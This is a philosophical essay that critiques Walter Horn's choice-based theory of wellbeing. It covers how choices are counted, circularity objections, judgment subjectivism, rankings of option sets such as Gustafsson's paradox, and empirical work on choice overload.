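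Horn also claims that CHOICE deals with pointless desires, and Horn is right about the following case. Suppose you want someone to discover, ten years after your death, that exactly 343 hickory trees in Louisiana have as many leaves as the tree on your front lawn had on a certain day in 2011. A simple desire theory implies that this discovery would make your life better. Horn replies that you haven't chosen anything, so the first condition fails. You could meet that condition by paying a botanist to look, but the discovery would then fail the second condition, because it would come too late to give you any further choices.

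Another advantage is that choices can be counted. A choice either happens or doesn't, whereas pleasures and desires vary in strength, and nobody has a good way to compare one person's headache with another's stomach ache. Horn hopes this will make it easier to calculate how well off people are, and he sees it as a basis for giving every vote equal weight.

Finally, Horn argues that CHOICE can explain why the things on an objective list are good for people. List theorists say that knowledge is good for people, for example, but find it hard to say why. On Horn's view, knowledge is good for those who choose it because it helps them choose successfully later. This explanation works better for learning to drive than for learning that an old friend has forgiven you, which may not open any new options.

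### Counting Helen's choices

The theory in *CHOICE* has attracted little published criticism, though Horn raises several of the main objections himself. The paper's PhilArchive page listed no citations in November 2025. Horn revised the paper for two chapters of his book *Democratic Theory Naturalized* (2020), which uses the theory to defend a form of populist democracy. The abstract of Layman's (2024) review, *Walter Horn, Democratic Theory Naturalized*, mentions criticism of the book's rejection of a moral basis for democracy. That criticism concerns Horn's politics more than his account of wellbeing. Horn's later work, as listed on PhilPeople, is mostly about voting, democracy and knowledge.

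One problem with the theory is that nobody knows how to count choices. Suppose Helen wants a new car. To buy one, she has to go to the dealership, and to get there she has to catch a bus, get out of bed and move her left leg. She may have made one choice or dozens. If more successful choices mean more wellbeing, then her wellbeing depends on how we count them.

Horn replies that any way of counting is acceptable if we use it consistently, and that the right one depends on what we want to know. For example, someone planning bus routes should count Helen's boarding the bus as a separate success, while someone studying artificial legs might also count her walk to the stop.

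Consistency isn't enough, because two consistent methods can rank the same outcomes differently. On one Saturday Helen buys the car, and on another she stays at home and orders two books. If we count only purchases, she has one success on the first Saturday and two on the second. If we also count the steps, she has four on the first (getting out of bed, boarding the bus, reaching the dealership and buying the car) and three on the second (getting out of bed and placing two orders). To choose between the methods, we need to know which successes matter. Horn says we should count "all and only what matters to us", but this brings back the judgements of importance that counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

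The problem is much less serious for a narrow question than for judging how well a whole life is going. A bus company comparing two timetables, for example, can count completed journeys and ignore the separate legs of each journey.

### Kidneys and yachts

Horn gives every successful choice the same weight in itself. It seems wrong that getting a kidney should count no more than getting a yacht, an objection he discusses in an interview with Marshall in *Democracy Naturalised*. He answers that choices also differ in fecundity, his term for how many further successful choices they are likely to produce. If Jones gets a kidney, he may live to make many more choices, while Smith's latest yacht will probably add few to the many he already has. If the transplant gives Jones ten more years and he makes ten successful choices a day, he will make about 36,500 more successful choices.

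This works when the serious choice is also the productive one, but sometimes it isn't. Suppose a woman can spend a week with her dying brother or building a film collection. The visit may lead to no further choices, while the collection will give her something she wants to watch every evening for years. CHOICE implies that the collection is better for her, and the visit may not meet the second condition. Horn could count every conversation during the visit as a separate success, but then the visit's value would depend on how he counts successes, when it ought to depend on how important the visit is.

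He argues that choices have to be equal for fecundity to matter. If a choice produced many successes that were all extremely unimportant, we would learn nothing of interest by counting them. This seems mistaken, because a calculation could weight each later success by its importance and still give credit for producing more of them. Someone would have to set the weights, which would make the calculation harder, but that difficulty isn't evidence that the weights are equal.

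Horn admits that equal weight doesn't follow from his definition and needs a separate axiom. He also accepts that anyone who adds up successful choices has to measure their importance or treat them all as equal, and that both options look objectionable. He prefers equality partly because he doesn't want some people's view of what is important to override other people's. That is a good reason to give Jones and Smith one vote each, but a much weaker reason to think that, apart from any effects on later choices, the yacht benefits Smith as much as the kidney benefits Jones.

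### Infants and the dying

People benefit from many things they never chose. Horn gives the example of a rain shower that comes when people need it. He says such things can be instrumentally good if they lead to successful free choices later, and he says the same about a baby reaching for a bottle. Food and vaccination are good for a baby because they help it grow into someone who can choose.

This account gives sensible results for most childcare, but its explanation is incomplete. A baby dying of an incurable illness seems better off as soon as a nurse relieves its pain, even though it will never make the later choices that are supposed to give its comfort value. Horn criticises a rival theory, on which people's wellbeing depends on their beliefs about what is good for them, because it can't explain what is good for babies, who have no such beliefs. His own theory does better only for babies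 who will grow up.

The end of life raises a similar difficulty. A woman in a hospice with an hour to live freely chooses to hear a favourite piece of music, and it is played for her. She will make no later choices that it could improve. Horn might appeal to the words "under ordinary conditions" in his definition, since music ordinarily leaves people refreshed. The music would then count as good for her because of an effect she won't live to have. A hedonist can say that the music is good for her because she enjoys it.

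### When successes rise and options fall

Horn concedes in a note that the standard is easy to apply in only a few cases, such as when someone can expect more successful choices and no fewer attractive options. He says that in many other cases it gives "no clear answer".

A woman who settles on a farm with her husband might now get most of what she sets out to get, but give up a dozen careers and cities she would have liked. Her brother might leave the same village for a large city, where he can apply for far more jobs he would love but fails to get most of them. The definition, read literally, can count both moves as good because it requires an increase either in the ability to choose successfully or in attractive options. Horn withdraws that verdict in a note for cases where one rises and the other falls.

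Horn defends the lack of an answer by saying that ordinary intuitions don't settle such cases either. That is fair, and friends of the brother and sister might well disagree about which had done better. But decisions about where to live and whom to marry very often involve giving up some options for others. A theory that gives no answer in these cases leaves out much of what people want to know when they ask whether their lives are going well. Horn would need to say how many extra successes make up for the loss of an attractive option. *Democratic Theory Naturalized* summarises what makes the world better for people as the "quantity and scope" of successful free choosings, a phrase that doesn't specify how to weigh quantity against scope.

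### Losing freedom for one's own good

Horn accepts that restricting someone's freedom can be good for them, especially if they are a child or a confused adult. If a friend takes a drunk man's car keys, the man loses one option but may keep many later ones. But Horn denies that a net long-term loss of autonomy can ever be good for anyone.

He says he can't prove this and that others disagree. To support it, he connects it with the revulsion many people feel at pleasure machines. He adds that anyone who tests the claim by adding up the happiness and misery a decision would cause has gone back to hedonism.

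That reply doesn't answer critics who care about something other than happiness. Suppose a man gives up most of his career and nearly all his free time to care for his disabled daughter. He would have had more successful choices and more attractive options if someone else had looked after her. He says his life is better for having done it, though it hasn't been especially happy. A critic who isn't a hedonist can think he is right because of his relationship with his daughter. Horn could say that the man chose freely, but Horn's theory also requires the choice to increase his later successes or options, and in this case it reduced both.

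Horn considers people who try to give up wanting anything, as some Buddhists do. He suggests treating the state they seek as something they choose, so that reaching it is a success. This satisfies the first condition, but it doesn't explain how someone who has stopped wanting things will go on to make more successful choices or find more options attractive, as the second condition requires.

He also resists paternalism by experts. In the interview with Marshall, he says that experts' forecasts about future successes can never make the person's own desires irrelevant, because both conditions are essential. A doctor who forces a healthy diet on Oona therefore can't give her something intrinsically good, since she hasn't chosen it. But if the doctor takes away the Camembert, and eating it would have made her seriously ill, he has removed something that wasn't good for her on Horn's theory, and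 she may have more free choices over her lifetime as a result. Horn's remaining defence is that even experts should make such forecasts with "extreme diffidence". This is a good reason to let Oona eat the cheese but a weaker reason to leave a heavy smoker alone, because doctors can predict the effects of smoking much more confidently.

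## The charge that choice-based accounts are circular

Under Horn's second condition, something a person freely chooses is good for them only if it will help bring about later successful choices or attractive options. A critic can ask what makes those later choices good. If the answer is that they lead to still further choices, the critic never seems to get an explanation.

Some people who call choice-based accounts circular object instead that we usually choose things because we think they will be good for us. If the choice itself creates the good, it is unclear what we could be right or wrong about. Other critics object that words such as "free", "successful" and "attractive" may already include the idea of what a person wants, or of what benefits them, in which case choice explains very little by itself. A reply that answers one of these objections often doesn't answer the others.

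### Value that is always one choice away

An invented calculation illustrates the complaint about endless further choices. Suppose each choice leads to exactly one more, and a choice is worth only what the next one is worth, multiplied by a discount factor $g$ because the future is uncertain. Every choice is in the same position, so every choice has the same value $V$, and

$$V = gV.$$

If $g$ is 0.9, $V$ must be zero, because zero is the only number equal to nine-tenths of itself. The chain can run forever and still contain no value. Removing the discount doesn't help, because the equation becomes $V = V$, which is true of every number, so choices could be worth ten, nothing or minus ten.

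Now suppose that each successful choice also counts 1 in itself:

$$V = 1 + gV, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{1}{1-g} = 10 \text{ when } g = 0.9.$$

Nine of the ten units come from later choices, but all ten depend on the 1. Changing it to 2 doubles the total, and changing it to 0 makes the total zero again. The same holds in a life that ends. With three choices, the last is worth 1, the one before it 1.9 and the first 2.71. Without the 1, the last choice has no value to pass back to the earlier ones, so all three are worth 0.

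Definitions that refer to themselves are harmless if they have a starting point, which mathematicians call a base case. For example, your ancestors are your parents and the parents of your ancestors. This definition uses the word "ancestors", but anyone who knows who your parents are can work out the rest. If we defined ancestors only as the parents of ancestors, we couldn't identify any.

It isn't as clear as it should be whether Horn's account has a base case. He avoids the simplest kind of circularity because his second condition refers to *successful* choices, not good ones. A choice succeeds if the person gets what they approved of beforehand, so an observer could count someone's successes without knowing whether any of them did the person good. But if getting what you approved of has no value in itself, it is hard to see why something should be good because it leads to more successful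 choices.

As the definition is written, the first condition, that the person freely chooses the thing, doesn't supply the missing 1, because free choice is necessary but not sufficient. A free and successful choice that leads to nothing further, like the dying woman's choice of music, gets 0. But Horn's separate axiom of equal weight seems to give every successful choice some value of its own, apart from its effects, as the formula with the 1 does.

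We think Horn would do better to adopt the formula and stop treating the second condition as a requirement. The music would then score 1. Oona's Camembert binge would also start at 1, but if the resulting illness prevented twenty later successes, the total would be −19, so the binge could still be bad for her under the theory. The drawback is that Horn would have to explain why a free, successful choice is worth anything by itself.

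He would probably call it an axiom. He concedes that his theory rests on something no observation could establish, and hopes to need only one or two such starting points, since even the strictest empiricism "must begin somewhere". That is fair, and nobody calls hedonism circular for stopping at pleasure. But Horn asks hedonists why pleasure should be valuable, and the same question applies to choice. Suppose a shopper takes one of two identical tins of soup. She chose freely and got what she chose, but it is hard to believe that choosing made her life any better. Someone getting into a hot bath after a day in the cold could much more easily say what was good about it.

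Horn relies on an axiom, but Campbell gives an argument in *What Makes for a Good Life?*. If outside objects gave us reasons to value them in themselves, value would have to be part of nature, which he finds implausible. He concludes that these reasons come from the process of choosing, and that deliberate choice has intrinsic value, not the object chosen. But a deliberate choice is also an event in the world, so Campbell needs to explain why choices can have intrinsic value if nothing else in nature can.

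Thomas Scanlon wrote in 1975 that desire theories recognise "the sovereignty of individual choice", a phrase Horn quotes when he lists their attractions. But respect for the chooser does not justify using choice to measure wellbeing, because it is just as good a reason to let the shopper have whichever tin she picks when neither would do her any good.

A base case therefore answers the charge of circular definition and leaves an ordinary disagreement about whether free choice has value in itself. But a base case doesn't help someone who is still trying to decide.

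### What the chooser was trying to get right

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Campbell asks the same question about wellbeing and answers that things are good for people because people choose them.

A nurse with two job offers, one in her home town and one abroad, might wonder which would be better for her. If whichever job she takes becomes good for her because she takes it, she can't get the answer wrong and could just as well decide by tossing a coin.

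Not every choice raises this problem. *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (Wall and Sobel, 2025) distinguishes subjective theories by the role they give to "warrantless" attitudes in grounding wellbeing. A taste for apricot jam over raspberry is a plausible example, since nothing about apricots makes it the correct taste to have. Someone who chooses the apricot isn't trying to get anything right, so there is no puzzle if it is good for her because she likes it. But an account that treats the nurse's decision like a choice of jam can't explain what she is trying to get right.

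Horn's theory gives the nurse more to investigate than Campbell's answer does. She can ask whether the job abroad, if she freely took it, would lead to more successful choices or more options that she wanted. The answer depends on things like the pay, the hours and her health, and she can be wrong about it. Her decision would satisfy the condition that she choose the job freely, but it wouldn't ensure that the job had those results. But this may not be what worried her. If she was worried about being lonely, Horn can take that into account only insofar as loneliness would reduce her later choices.

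In an early exchange about this problem, Ralph Barton Perry objected to letting judgements create value. He held that a thing has value because somebody takes an interest in it. Orlie Pell suggested that, since judging is a way of valuing, he should also say that a thing must be *judged* valuable to be valuable. In the reply that *CHOICE* quotes, Perry called this a "fatal admission". He thought that the interest comes first, and that the judgement is a report about it that may be mistaken. For example, a man might judge that a quiet holiday would be good for him when his real interest is in company.

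Horn extends this reply to choice, since choosing isn't judging either, so his theory doesn't have to make anyone infallible. But a theory based on choice gives less guidance than one based on interest. The nurse already has interests when she begins to deliberate, so on Perry's view she can examine them and judge which job would serve them. She doesn't make her choice until she finishes deliberating. If she tried to find out whether the job abroad was good for her by finding out whether she would choose it, she would be predicting a decision she still has to make.

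### Believing that something is good for you

Dale Dorsey defends judgment subjectivism, a theory close to the one that Pell urged on Perry. According to this theory, what is good for a person is whatever she would believe to be good for her under the right conditions. Kelley (2021) sets out the theory and argues against it in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*. The theory does not involve choice, but it is a useful test of whether an attitude can create the good that it is about.

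Dorsey starts from the thought that nothing can be good for a person if it is alien to her. He thinks desire is the wrong attitude to rely on, because a recovering addict may want a drug without valuing it. He therefore ties wellbeing to what people value, and explains valuing as believing that something is good for oneself. Two conditions deal with careless beliefs. Someone who believes that being a philosopher is good for her, but that none of the things philosophers do are good for her, has to make her beliefs coherent. Someone who believes it because she expects fame and fortune has to consider fully what being a philosopher might be like. The result is that

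> $x$ is good for $S$ if and only if $S$ would believe that $x$ is good for $S$, given coherent beliefs about her own good and full consideration of the relevant ways $x$ might be.

"Good for $S$" appears on both sides of the formula. If the formula were an account of what the words mean, then believing that philosophy is good for you would mean believing that you would believe that it is good for you, and so on. Dorsey can avoid the regress by offering the formula as an account of what *makes* things good. People knew that their cups held water long before anyone knew what water was made of, and they can likewise believe that something is good for them without a theory of why. The guidance problem is harder to avoid. A person who is fully considering philosophy wants to know whether it is good for her, but on this theory the right conclusion is right only because she would reach it.

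Kelley's objection concerns people who believe that nothing is good or bad for anyone. Felicity, an invented philosophy professor, became convinced of this in a graduate seminar. She goes on to have a happy marriage, loving children, many friends and a successful career, plays the piano expertly, and dies painlessly at 85. Mallory came to the same view in a similar seminar, but she is now in a secret prison where her captors torture her every day. Neither woman would change her mind on reflection. Judgment subjectivism therefore implies that nothing benefits Felicity after the seminar. If we extend it to harms in the obvious way, nothing harms Mallory either, and the two women's lives from then on are equally good for them.

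Kelley expects a defender to object that this begs the question, and replies that almost any counterexample to a philosophical theory would do so by that standard. We find the cases convincing, because torture would still harm someone who had won an argument about metaphysics.

Horn's theory handles Felicity's case much better. Whatever she believes about welfare, she spends decades freely choosing whom to marry, what to write and what to play, and those choices open up others, while Mallory can choose almost nothing. The comparison supports Horn's claim that choosing is different from believing, but it doesn't show that choice is the source of Felicity's wellbeing, since a hedonist would attribute it to her enjoyment.

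Felicity's case also weakens the guidance objection, which assumes that people choose things because they think those things are good for them. Felicity doesn't think that about anything, and presumably plays the piano because she loves music. If many ordinary choices are like this, a theory can hold that they create value without implying that people's reasons for choosing were confused. The nurse, however, did ask what would be better for her, and her question still needs an answer.

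Theories based on a person's judgement of their whole life face a similar difficulty. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that theories based on life satisfaction, or on desires about one's life as a whole, are the only ones on which individuals really decide what makes their lives go well, and that this kind of subjectivism is implausible. Eric Wiland makes the charge of circularity in *The Circularity of Welfare Judgements* (*The Journal of Ethics*, November 2025). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, some theories make living well depend on whether you think you are living well, and so include what they are meant to explain in the explanation. Wiland therefore looks for a more moderate view, and one candidate he raises is that a person's opinion of their life adds only a small amount to their welfare.

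To see how far this would help, suppose that a life goes well if it reaches 10 units, and that thinking it goes well adds 1. A woman with 4 units from other sources who thinks she is living well has 5, so she is wrong. A woman with 9.5 units from other sources has 10.5 if she thinks she is living well and 9.5 if she thinks she isn't, so she is right either way. The circle now affects only people with between 9 and 10 units from other sources, but they still can't find out whether their lives are going well by asking themselves.

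Some attitudes defeat themselves. *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* (Davies, 2023) starts from a known problem for desire theories. Epimenides wants an apple with intensity 5 and doesn't get it. He also wants, with intensity 10, his life to go badly. If this second desire is satisfied, his life scores $-5 + 10 = 5$, so it is going well and the desire is not satisfied after all. If the desire is not satisfied, his life scores $-5 - 10 = -15$, so it is going badly and the desire is satisfied.

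Judgment subjectivism avoids this paradox, because nobody can coherently judge that it would be good for them if their life went badly for them. But Davies describes another paradox that it doesn't avoid. Nine of Pythagoras's judgments about his own good have come true, one is undecided, and the rest have failed, leaving his wellbeing at neutral. The undecided judgment is that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgments came true. If this judgment comes true, the total is ten, which means it hasn't come true. If it doesn't come true, the total stays at nine, which means it has.

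Davies argues that requiring coherence won't help, because Pythagoras is only unlucky. If eight of the others had come true, he could have had what he valued. He is like a customer who wants two cakes but can afford only one. A theorist could exclude values that can't be realised together. But then a woman who valued being a chef and being an accountant would lose nothing by giving up accountancy, and it would be hard to see why she found the decision difficult.

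The same puzzle arises for Horn if Pythagoras *chooses* that fewer than ten of his choices should ever succeed, since nobody can then say whether he has had nine successes or ten. It matters less under Horn's definition, because a cap on Pythagoras's successes won't increase them, so it presumably fails the second condition and isn't good for him either way. The repaired formula is still affected, because it gives every success a value of 1. But few people have ambitions like this, and we wouldn't reject the formula because of them.

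### What "free", "successful" and "attractive" already assume

Horn explains all three terms by what a person wants or approves of. In a note to *CHOICE*, he acknowledges that his theory is closely related to desire theories but says it differs by ignoring the strength of desires and by requiring both freedom and an increase in later opportunities. These differences are real; for example, most desire theorists think that satisfying a stronger desire benefits a person more, according to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014).

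Relying on desire doesn't make a definition of wellbeing circular, since we can find out what someone wants without knowing what is good for them. But it does make it less obvious that *choice* is what makes something good for a person. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley, 2013) develops an approach on which it is good for people to realise the goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify. Suppose a man's parents apprenticed him to a violin maker at fifteen without asking him, and he came to care about the craft more than anything else. On this approach, the skill he achieves is good for him. To reach the same conclusion, Horn would have to find a later moment when the man chose the craft. Horn could cite every morning the man went to the workshop, but the man's devotion seems to explain why the skill is good for him better than his attendance does.

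The account would be circular if any of the three terms meant something like "beneficial", and "approve" might. If approving of a job means judging that it would be good for you, then success is defined in terms of wellbeing and wellbeing in terms of success. Horn's reply that choosing isn't believing helps here too, because he can understand approval as being drawn towards something. But he also allows that such attitudes involve some judgement, so he would have to show that the judgement isn't about the person's own good.

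"Free" is the term we worry about most. A heroin user and a man who runs ten miles every day both crave what they do, feel terrible if they miss a day, and would find it very hard to stop. If we call only the heroin user unfree because heroin is bad for him and running is good for the runner, we have used a view about wellbeing to decide which choices are free. Horn then couldn't use freedom to explain why heroin isn't good for the user.

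One way to avoid this is to ask each man whether he would get rid of his craving if he could. The runner would probably keep his, while many heroin users would give theirs up. A heroin user who was content with his habit would count as free, so Horn could explain why the drug was bad for him only by the damage it did to his later choices. That seems acceptable. The test ties the theory more closely to desire, because it depends on what people want themselves to want, but it doesn't require a prior view of what benefits them.

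### Choice as evidence of a good that lies elsewhere

Someone who takes choice only as evidence of wellbeing, as Hausman does, can avoid the first two complaints. On this view, the value comes from whatever wellbeing consists in, so no chain of choices has to generate it. The nurse's question also has an answer before she decides. She is trying to judge which job would be better for her, and her choice is evidence of what she concluded. Horn can't give this reply without abandoning his theory that choice is part of what creates the good.

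Bernheim and Rangel's standard for planners isn't circular either, but the nurse can't use it to make up her mind, since it needs her choices as data.

The complaint about vocabulary also applies, in a different form, when choice is treated only as evidence of wellbeing, because observers have to decide which choices to count. Suppose an economist excludes all cigarette purchases as mistakes because smoking is bad for people, then reports that the remaining purchases show how well people look after their health. His conclusion results from the exclusion. To find out whether people choose what is good for them, he would have to include the cigarettes and compare the purchases with something that isn't a choice, such as the buyers' medical records.

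## Whether more attractive options make a person better off

Under Horn's second condition, a free choice can be good for someone because it leaves them with more options they find attractive. Attractive options can serve as a measure of wellbeing only if an observer can tell which of two sets of options is better, and people with the better set end up better off. Economists have proposed many rules for ranking sets. Psychologists have tested the effects of having more options, often with small goods such as jam and chocolates.

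### Two menus

Suppose Ana can eat supper at one of two cafés. The corner café has fresh soup, yesterday's soup and a stale sandwich. The station café has a curry and an omelette. Tonight she would most like the fresh soup, then the curry, then the omelette. Sugden's Opportunity Criterion can't rank the menus, because neither includes everything on the other.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that three plausible axioms allow only one ranking. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, gives the axioms in symbols, where $A \succsim B$ means that set $A$ offers at least as much freedom of choice as set $B$, $\succ$ means more and $\sim$ means the same amount:

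1. $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$. Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. $\{x, y\} \succ \{x\}$ if $x$ and $y$ are different. Two options offer more freedom than one.
3. $A \succsim B$ if and only if $A \cup \{z\} \succsim B \cup \{z\}$, where $z$ is in neither set. Adding the same new option to both sets doesn't change their ranking.

If the ranking is also transitive, the set with more options always offers more freedom. In the café example, fresh soup alone and curry alone tie by the first axiom, and by the third they still tie when yesterday's soup is added to both. Yesterday's soup alone also ties with the omelette alone, so adding the curry to both gives another tie. By transitivity, the two soups offer as much freedom as the curry and the omelette. Fresh soup and the sandwich offer more freedom than fresh soup alone, so by the third axiom the two soups and the sandwich offer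 more than the two soups. The corner café's three options therefore offer more freedom than the curry and the omelette.

Pattanaik and Xu called this way of counting "naive". Amartya Sen and others have objected that it ignores how good the options are. By the first axiom, a menu with only a rotten apple offers as much freedom as a menu with only a good one. Sen gives the example of someone who would choose to spend Sunday reading *Cymbeline*. Ordering her to read it reduces her freedom, but Sen thinks it absurd to say that she is just as unfree as if she were ordered to read a matinee idol's memoirs.

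The standard rule in economics looks only at the best option in each set. By this rule the corner café still wins, but because of the fresh soup. Ryan reports a theorem by David Kreps (1979) that shows what the rule assumes. If a ranking is complete and transitive, it is a best-option ranking exactly when

$$A \succsim B \;\Rightarrow\; A \sim A \cup B.$$

In other words, if the corner café is at least as good as the station café, Ana gains nothing from being able to order from both menus. This is reasonable if she already knows she will order the soup.

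If she has to pick a café the day before, she may not know what she will want. Kreps also studied this kind of preference for flexibility. In a simple version, the value of a menu is

$$V(A) = \sum_s p_s \max_{x \in A} u_s(x),$$

where $p_s$ is the chance that Ana will be in mood $s$ and $u_s(x)$ is how much she would like option $x$ in that mood. Suppose that if she wants something light, the fresh soup is worth 10 to her, the curry 6 and the omelette 5. If she wants something filling, the curry is worth 10, the omelette 7 and the fresh soup 4. The other two dishes are always worse than the fresh soup. If the moods are equally likely, the corner café is worth $(10+4)/2 = 7$ and the station café $(6+10)/2 = 8$, so she should now pick the station café. A café that served everything would be worth 10. The omelette adds nothing, because she prefers the curry in either mood.

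An observer who doesn't know Ana's tastes could instead count the options that a reasonable person might like best. *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, by Puppe and Xu, characterises such a rule. The observer combines the two menus, keeps the options that come top under at least one reasonable preference, and checks which menu contains more of them. A reasonable person might like the fresh soup, the curry or the omelette best, but nobody would pick the stale sandwich or yesterday's soup over fresh soup, so the station café ranks higher, with two such options to one. If every option could reasonably come top, the rule is the same as counting all the options on each menu. If there is only one reasonable preference and it has no ties, the rule is the same as comparing the best option on each menu.

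But Puppe and Xu show that their rule can rank menus in a circle. In a version of their example using food, one café has three day-old curries (mild, medium and hot), a second has soup and an omelette, and a third has only a fresh curry with the chilli on the side. The day-old curries beat the soup and omelette by three to two, since different curry lovers would want different ones. The soup and omelette beat the fresh curry by two to one. But the fresh curry beats the day-old curries by one to nothing, because everyone would rather have it than any of them. An observer can't use the rule as it stands to say which of the three menus is best. The observer also has to decide which preferences are reasonable, which is a judgement about what is worth wanting.

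### Gustafsson's paradox

These rules disagree partly because they measure different things. Options may be valuable because they help people get what they want, or it may be valuable in itself to have a choice. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that the second view leads to a contradiction. He gives five conditions that he thinks must hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake:

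1. If a rational person could prefer either of two options, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one of them.
2. Adding options that every rational person would rank below something already available doesn't improve freedom of choice.
3. Adding options never makes freedom of choice worse.
4. If two sets each contain a single option, neither offers better freedom of choice than the other.
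5. "At least as good freedom of choice as" is transitive.

In his example, a person might buy insurance ($b$), skip it ($s$) or get it free ($f$). Rational people can disagree about whether to buy or skip, since buying is safer and skipping is cheaper, but all of them would rather get the insurance free. Then

$$\{f\} \sim \{b, s, f\} \succsim \{b, s\} \succ \{b\}.$$

The first step holds because adding $b$ and $s$ to the free insurance can't improve freedom of choice, by condition 2, and can't worsen it, by condition 3. The second step uses condition 3 again, and the last uses condition 1. By transitivity, being forced to take free insurance offers better freedom of choice than being forced to buy insurance. But condition 4 rules this out, since neither person has any choice.

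Gustafsson concludes that we should give up condition 1, because it is the only one that implies that any two sets differ in this kind of value. Freedom of choice could still be valuable as a means to other things.

Someone who values options by counting them can drop condition 2 instead. Counting satisfies the other four conditions but violates this one, because $\{b, s, f\}$ has three options and $\{f\}$ has one. Thomas Hurka defends the violation by arguing that agency is valuable. A person with ten options can turn down nine and is responsible for doing so, whereas a person with only the best option can't turn anything down.

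Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss lets her keep her salary or take any lower one, without pressing her to accept a cut. It is hard to believe that being able to refuse so many lower salaries does her any good. He also defends condition 2 in two steps. First, a person who has one free insurance policy is offered two more that differ from it in no way worth caring about, which shouldn't improve the value of their freedom of choice. Second, the two additions are made worse, so that one becomes paid insurance and the other becomes no insurance. That shouldn't improve it either. Someone who counts options has to reject the first step and say that three near-identical policies are better than one. We find this hard to accept as a claim about value, though it may be acceptable as a claim about the amount of freedom.

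Horn counts only attractive options, but this still breaks one of the conditions, whether we judge each option by itself or against the alternatives. Take someone who would be content either to buy insurance or to skip it, and who is then offered free insurance. If we judge each option by itself, she now has three attractive options, which breaks condition 2 just as ordinary counting does. If we judge the options against each other, she no longer wants to buy or skip, so the free offer reduces her attractive options from two to one, which breaks condition 3.

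The second reading is worse for a measure of wellbeing. Gustafsson considers a case in which people disagree strongly about whether to buy or skip, but each person likes the free policy very slightly more than their own favourite. On the second reading, the free offer would destroy a valuable choice in return for a tiny improvement in the outcome. A defender would have to say either that people are worse off overall or that the tiny improvement outweighs the loss. A measure based on the first reading would sometimes count options that nobody needs as a benefit, but it would never rate people as worse off because something better had become available.

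Jones and Sugden, who proved a similar theorem in 1982, explained their result by distinguishing two meanings of "the value of freedom of choice": the value of being able to satisfy many reasonable preferences, and the value of making significant decisions. A free policy adds to the first, since it suits everyone, but makes the decision trivial. Gustafsson answers that the contradiction returns when the two kinds of value are combined. This doesn't seem to follow. If the combined value includes being able to satisfy reasonable preferences, then being given free insurance is better than being forced to pay for it, so condition 4 is false for that value. The theorem shows that no single kind of value can satisfy all five conditions, which is weaker than the claim that choice is valuable only as a means.

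### Jam and chocolates

None of these arguments is evidence of what happens to people when they get more options. The best-known evidence that extra options can discourage people from buying is a field experiment in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000). A tasting table in a Californian supermarket displayed either 24 jams or 6. About 60% of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display, compared with 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Overall, about 2 in every hundred passing shoppers bought jam when the table had 24 kinds, compared with about 12 when it had 6.

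Sales are a poor measure of whether the shoppers were better off, since someone who didn't buy jam may not have needed any. In a more relevant experiment from the same paper, people who chose a chocolate from 30 were less satisfied with it than people who chose from 6.

Later researchers found that the effect was much less general than these results suggest. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd's *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with a total of 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was almost zero, but the results varied widely, and people did worse with more options in some experiments and better in others.

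In *Choice Overload*, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) tried to explain this variation using 99 observations from 7,202 participants. They identified four things that affect whether a larger selection causes trouble: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the decision is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve by looking. Once they took these into account, they found a significant overall effect of selection size. The two analyses are compatible, because we would expect an average near zero if large selections help people who know what they want and hinder people who don't.

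A small calculation shows how this could happen even if every option is attractive. Suppose that a shopper would get between 100 and 200 units of enjoyment from any jam on the table, with all values in between equally likely. She can find out which jam she likes best only by trying them, and each one costs her 1 unit of time and effort. The best of $n$ jams is worth on average

$$100 + 100 \times \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

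The best of six jams is worth about 186, and the best of 24 is worth 196. After subtracting 1 for each jam she tries, she ends up with about 180 from the small table and 172 from the large one. She would do best with nine jams, for a total of 181.

If a shopper choosing among 24 jams can stop after trying nine, the other fifteen do her no harm. A large selection hurts her only if she feels she has to try everything, or if the good jams are harder to find among so many. The arrangement of the options therefore matters a lot. A shop could put a few jams at the front and still stock all 24, so a shopper who already knew she wanted apricot could go straight to it.

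### Keeping the option to change one's mind

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, studied the option to change one's mind after making a choice, which people usually want. Photography students made prints and had to choose one to keep. Some could change their minds over the next few days, while for others the decision was final. Those who could swap liked their prints less than those who couldn't, although students expected the option to make no difference.

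Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that someone who is stuck with a print tends to find reasons to like it, while someone who can still exchange it has less need to. In a further experiment, most participants wanted to be able to change their minds, even though this interfered with finding reasons to like their choice, which would have made them more satisfied.

The effort of comparing many items doesn't explain this result, because the students chose between the same two prints whether or not they could change their minds later. They chose to have that chance but liked their prints less when they had it, so choice and liking give opposite answers about whether it made them better off.

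Even so, being able to reverse a decision is sometimes worth much more than the satisfaction people lose by having that option. A tenant who discovers damp in a flat, or a patient who reacts badly to a drug, has much more to gain from it than someone whose print turns out to be slightly blurred. The experiments give us a reason to expect people to overvalue reversible decisions when the alternatives are similarly good and little can go wrong.

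### Horn's reply to Schwartz

In *The Paradox of Choice*, the psychologist Barry Schwartz complains that having too many sizes and styles of jeans to choose from can paralyse people. In a note to *CHOICE*, Horn replies that unattractive options don't count, so adding jeans that a shopper would never wear doesn't improve her position. Horn also objects that Schwartz assumes without argument that wellbeing has to do with happiness as surveys measure it, and denies that the happiest people are by definition the best off.

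The first answer works for many real selections, where the difficulty is finding the few attractive items. But Horn's answer leaves out how unattractive options can stop people from finding attractive ones. If a shopper gives up before she reaches the jeans she would have liked, the jeans she didn't like have prevented a successful choice, and Horn should count that loss.

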